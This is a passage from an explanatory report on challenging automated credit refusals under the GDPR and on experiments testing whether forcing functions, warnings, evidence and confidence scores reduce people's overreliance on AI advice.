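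Believing that a decision is fair is a poor substitute for being able to challenge it. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan because its records wrongly list a debt as hers. If the bank's letter persuades her that the refusal was fair, she has less reason to challenge it. The chance to appeal can also make the process seem fairer than it is, since a reviewer who sees the same false debt will probably reach the same decision. A review is much more useful if the applicant can add evidence, such as a letter from the phone company confirming that the debt isn't hers, and if the reviewer has the power to approve the loan.

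### Would applicants game the system?

One objection to disclosure is that applicants who know the rule can change their answers or behaviour to improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. This risk depends on which information the model uses.

Suppose a bank finds that 20 of its 100 night-time applicants (20%) default, compared with 45 of its 900 daytime applicants (5%). If the bank reveals this, everyone will apply during the day. The same 65 people will default, but the time of their application will no longer help the bank identify them.

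An applicant who learns that an unpaid debt lowered her score can improve it by paying the debt, which may also make her a safer borrower. She can't easily hide the debt, because the bank gets the information from a credit bureau. The bank should therefore want applicants to act on this kind of disclosure.

So the objection justifies keeping some fraud checks secret, but it only weakly supports hiding the main grounds for a refusal. If a factor stops working as soon as people hear about it, the bank was relying on a habit that people could have changed at any time. A letter explaining one refusal also reveals far less than the complete rule, which the GDPR doesn't require a lender to publish.

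### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could withhold further information from CK because its method was a trade secret. This concern has some basis, because a competitor could copy a published formula for free, and a scoring company that expected this would have less reason to develop a better one.

The Court of Justice of the EU held that a company can't withhold information just by declaring it secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

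Letting a court or authority check whether an explanation is true is a sensible compromise, because competitors don't get to see the formula. An applicant could rarely check the explanation herself, even if she had the formula. But she has to trust a judgement based on evidence she may never see, and the authority needs staff who understand the model.

It can also be too slow for most people to pursue over a small sum. CK's case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month, and more than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the European ruling, which the Austrian court then had to apply.

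### Who carries the burden?

The most serious objection is that individual rights make the victims of a faulty system responsible for finding its faults. Suppose a bank's rule wrongly refuses loans to 100 people because it ignores their income. If they read the exact rule and do as well as the participants in the FCA experiment, 31 will realise that something is wrong. If half of those complain, and a reviewer agrees with half of the complaints, about eight will get their loans. The bank could help all 100 by testing and correcting the rule.

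The people who complain are also unlikely to be typical. Challenging a bank takes time, confidence and a good command of the language, so a complaints system may correct mistakes mainly for people who already have advantages.

Individual rights are still useful, partly because people can use them together. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), a German news page, describes how Uber drivers used GDPR requests for their data to defend their rights as workers. If a hundred rejected applicants compared their files, they might also find a pattern that none of them could see alone.

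The proposed GDPR reform could make this riskier. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), governments want to let organisations treat requests as excessive if they can demonstrate "an abusive intention", such as a large number of similar requests made only to harm the organisation. Applicants looking for errors wouldn't meet that description, but a bank could still accuse them of abusive intent and delay its answer.

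Regulators can also look for faults that individuals miss. The European Parliament and Council's July regulation lets public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination laws obtain documentation on AI systems through national market surveillance authorities. But most EU countries were not on track to set up those authorities by the August 2026 deadline, according to the Data Protection Report. Developers of credit-scoring systems also don't have to produce most of the documentation until December 2027, so until then people who have been refused credit will have to do much of the work of finding faulty rules.

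## What makes people check a recommendation before following it?

Fewer loan applicants would need to challenge a refusal if loan officers caught the AI system's mistakes first. Explanations alone rarely help people catch these mistakes, so researchers have also tried making people think before they see the advice, warning them about errors, showing them the underlying evidence and displaying the system's confidence. Several of these methods reduce overreliance, but some also make people reject more good advice, and few have worked on more than one kind of task.

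### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes someone think, such as a checklist a doctor completes before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time.

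Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

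The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI on questions the AI got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also lost some of the benefit of good advice. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. On the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, the forcing designs did not significantly reduce overreliance.

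Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. People rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, and their trust at 3.72 and 3.91. Both differences could be due to chance, although people did find the forcing designs more complex. The claim rests mostly on correlations showing that people who liked or trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Those correlations could also arise because noticing the system's errors made people like it less.

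The designs also take different amounts of time. A 30-second wait would add 20 minutes to the loan officer's forty files, while deciding first would require her to assess every file herself. As the skin-diagnosis experiments showed, deciding first doesn't always make the final decision more accurate.

### Reminders, highlights and missing answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three less demanding designs in an experiment with 400 people. Everyone answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and then answered again, so the results show the effect each design had beyond that of answering alone first. The next table covers logic questions from the American law school entrance test, and only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

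| Design | What it asked of people | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | Nothing extra | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | Read a reminder to verify the advice | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighting | Interpret colours marking uncertain words | 38% | 48% |
| Answer left out | Work out the answer from the AI's argument | 37% | 42% |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both clearly reduced overreliance. They also seem to have increased underreliance, though this could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. People were about 1.2 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice when they got ordinary advice, and about 1.6 times as likely when it came with the disclaimer.

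The disclaimer added hardly any time. Leaving out the answer added the most, and it nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice in a second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar. People rated all three designs less helpful than ordinary advice, and highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate.

None of the designs made people better at telling good advice from bad on the bean task, so a bank can't assume that a disclaimer would work for loans. Participants also answered only four questions. A loan officer who sees the same reminder on every file will probably stop reading it, a risk Bo and colleagues acknowledge.

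Prompts that ask people to question an AI's reasoning have even less support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group got a prompt to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another got a prompt asking what would happen if an important step changed, and a third got both.

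The prompt about assumptions worked better against overreliance than the what-if prompt, but not significantly better than no prompt at all. The abstract nevertheless recommends it as the most effective way to reduce overreliance. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered questions about assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a plan correctly, compared with people who had no prompt. These results don't justify adding either prompt.

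### Warning people about mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether each tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. They classified 60 samples with an AI's help and then 25 without it.

The AI was biased. It was always wrong about samples whose cells were split 60 to 40 in a particular direction, and right about all the others. The table shows how often people misclassified those samples.

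| | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (175 people)** | | |
| Told that 20% of its advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Told that 80% of its advice was right | 20% | 13% |
| Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2 (198 people)** | | |
| Warned that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3 (243 people)** | | |
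| Warned that AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Warned, but never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, telling people that 20% of the advice was wrong significantly reduced errors compared with telling them nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted stage. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state the error rate than the accuracy rate. On average, people told the error rate did make fewer errors than people told the accuracy rate, but the difference could be due to chance.

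The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment, but in the third the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. A bank could not be confident that such a warning would work.

People also picked up some of the AI's bias. In the third experiment, after the AI was switched off, those who had used it without a warning made its characteristic mistake four times as often as people who had never used it. Warned participants made fewer of these mistakes, but their error rate did not differ significantly from that of either other group, so it is unclear whether the warning protected them. The second experiment gives better evidence that a warning can protect people.

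The bias also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI tended to classify these as the AI would have, and none of the warnings clearly prevented this. A loan officer could similarly learn from a system to refuse people with short credit histories, and keep doing so even when the system is down.

Participants seem to have known roughly how often the AI was wrong. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who received its advice said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%; the true rate was 17%. Checking was also easy, since people without AI were almost always right about these samples. So knowing the error rate and being able to check easily are not always enough to make people check. A warning that named the kind of case the AI got wrong might have worked better, but the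 experiments did not test one.

In the first experiment, the warnings did not make people less accurate when the AI was right. But the task was so easy that people hardly needed the advice, so the result is weak evidence on whether warnings would make people rely too little on AI in harder decisions.

### Showing the evidence

People can also check an AI's answer against the material behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

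One group got an explanation of the AI's verdict, a second got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got neither. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts. Overall, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

About 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. By contrast, participants in Ding and colleagues' study of ChatGPT checked only about a tenth of the answers that had citations. In the first study, having the documents one click away in the same window probably helped. Participants there also had up to five minutes for each claim and little else to do.

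Participants read less when they had an explanation. Those without one opened 83% or more of the documents, depending on how the researchers counted, while those with one were much less likely to open them all. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, and those who received explanations said they had used the explanations in about 60%.

People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Trust may have led them to read less of the evidence, or reading the evidence may have lowered their trust. Lower trust doesn't guarantee better checking, since PaperTrail made people more sceptical without making them edit more.

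Warren and colleagues report that people with more trust followed the AI more often overall (a correlation of 0.43), but that the correlation was negative within each of the three groups. The groups were too similar for both results to be plausible, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

Everyone in the experiment could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether evidence reduces overreliance. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of quality. A loan officer might likewise trust a credit file because it lists exact amounts and dates, even if the debts belong to someone else.

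### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help people decide which recommendations to check. In the earlier example, 9 of the 60 recommendations with 90% confidence were wrong, as were 11 of the 40 with 70% confidence. If the loan officer has time to check 40 files thoroughly, she will come across 11 errors if she chooses the low-confidence files and about eight if she chooses at random.

A confidence score can help people choose which files to check only if it varies from file to file. If 80 of the system's 100 recommendations are right and it gives every file a confidence of 80%, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't show which recommendations are more likely to be wrong.

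Poor calibration also leads to mistakes. Suppose the officer is right about 75% of applications on her own. It makes sense for her to defer to recommendations that are right 90% of the time. But if recommendations marked as 90% likely to be right are correct only 70% of the time, she will make five more mistakes in every 100 decisions by deferring to them than by deciding on her own.

People respond to confidence scores even when the scores are uninformative. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues chose claims on which the AI was as likely to be wrong at high certainty as at low certainty. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

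### Confidence when two AIs disagree

Comparing confidence scores from different systems is even harder, because one system's 90% may mean something different from another's. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer together.

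On one question, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. It answered nitrogen, which is correct. One AI then answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept its answer.

Teams seldom mentioned confidence scores when they revised an answer. When they relied on the scores, they were right only 52% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and helped teams abandon wrong answers about 12% more often.

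A good explanation could outweigh a higher confidence score. In one case, an AI with 95% confidence agreed with a team of players, and another with 80% confidence disagreed. The players preferred the second AI's explanation because it quoted the question, and they switched to its answer, which was right. This was not a controlled experiment, and AIs may write better explanations for questions that are easier for them.

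Overall, teams' own first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. They were most likely to go wrong when one AI agreed with their mistake. In those cases, they failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Making people decide first carries this risk because they may then treat any agreement as confirmation.

In another part of the game, the AIs answered on their own unless a team muted them. Teams therefore had to decide whether to delegate before seeing an answer, and they relied mostly on each AI's recent record. Muting improved the scores of eight of the nine teams, but 73% of these decisions came later than they should have.

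### Checking outside the laboratory

Experiments give people a reason to check that they may not have in ordinary life. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with language models. In about 369,000 of these, a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted the replies into three types:

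- **Checking:** asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "What is your source?"
- **Challenging:** disputing the answer or offering a correction.
- **Accepting:** carrying on without visibly doing either.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges, but in a tenth of the conversations with at least five such exchanges, they questioned at least 71% of the answers. This group included 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5% of those about writing, perhaps because users soon find out whether a technical fix works.

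The wording of an answer made less difference. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In technical conversations, uncertainty was more clearly associated with checking than with challenging. When an answer suggested verification, both ratios were about 23% higher, though this may be because the AI suggested it more often when the subject was doubtful.

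Users often had no source in front of them to check. Software flagged about 32% of the answers as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, though the figure is closer to 21% after correcting for false detections. Only 1.3% of the answers included a web address, but the records may have lost some links that users originally saw.

These records can't show whether people checked well. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so they could not measure whether people relied on the AI too much or too little. Someone who challenged an answer may have been wrong, and someone who asked the AI "Are you sure?" was only consulting the same system again. The records also leave out anything users did elsewhere, so a person who looked up the answer, found that it was right and carried on would count as accepting it, just like someone who never checked.

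The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and who may not be typical. The records also leave out exchanges in which the user never replied, such as when someone copied an answer into their work and left, or distrusted one and gave up.
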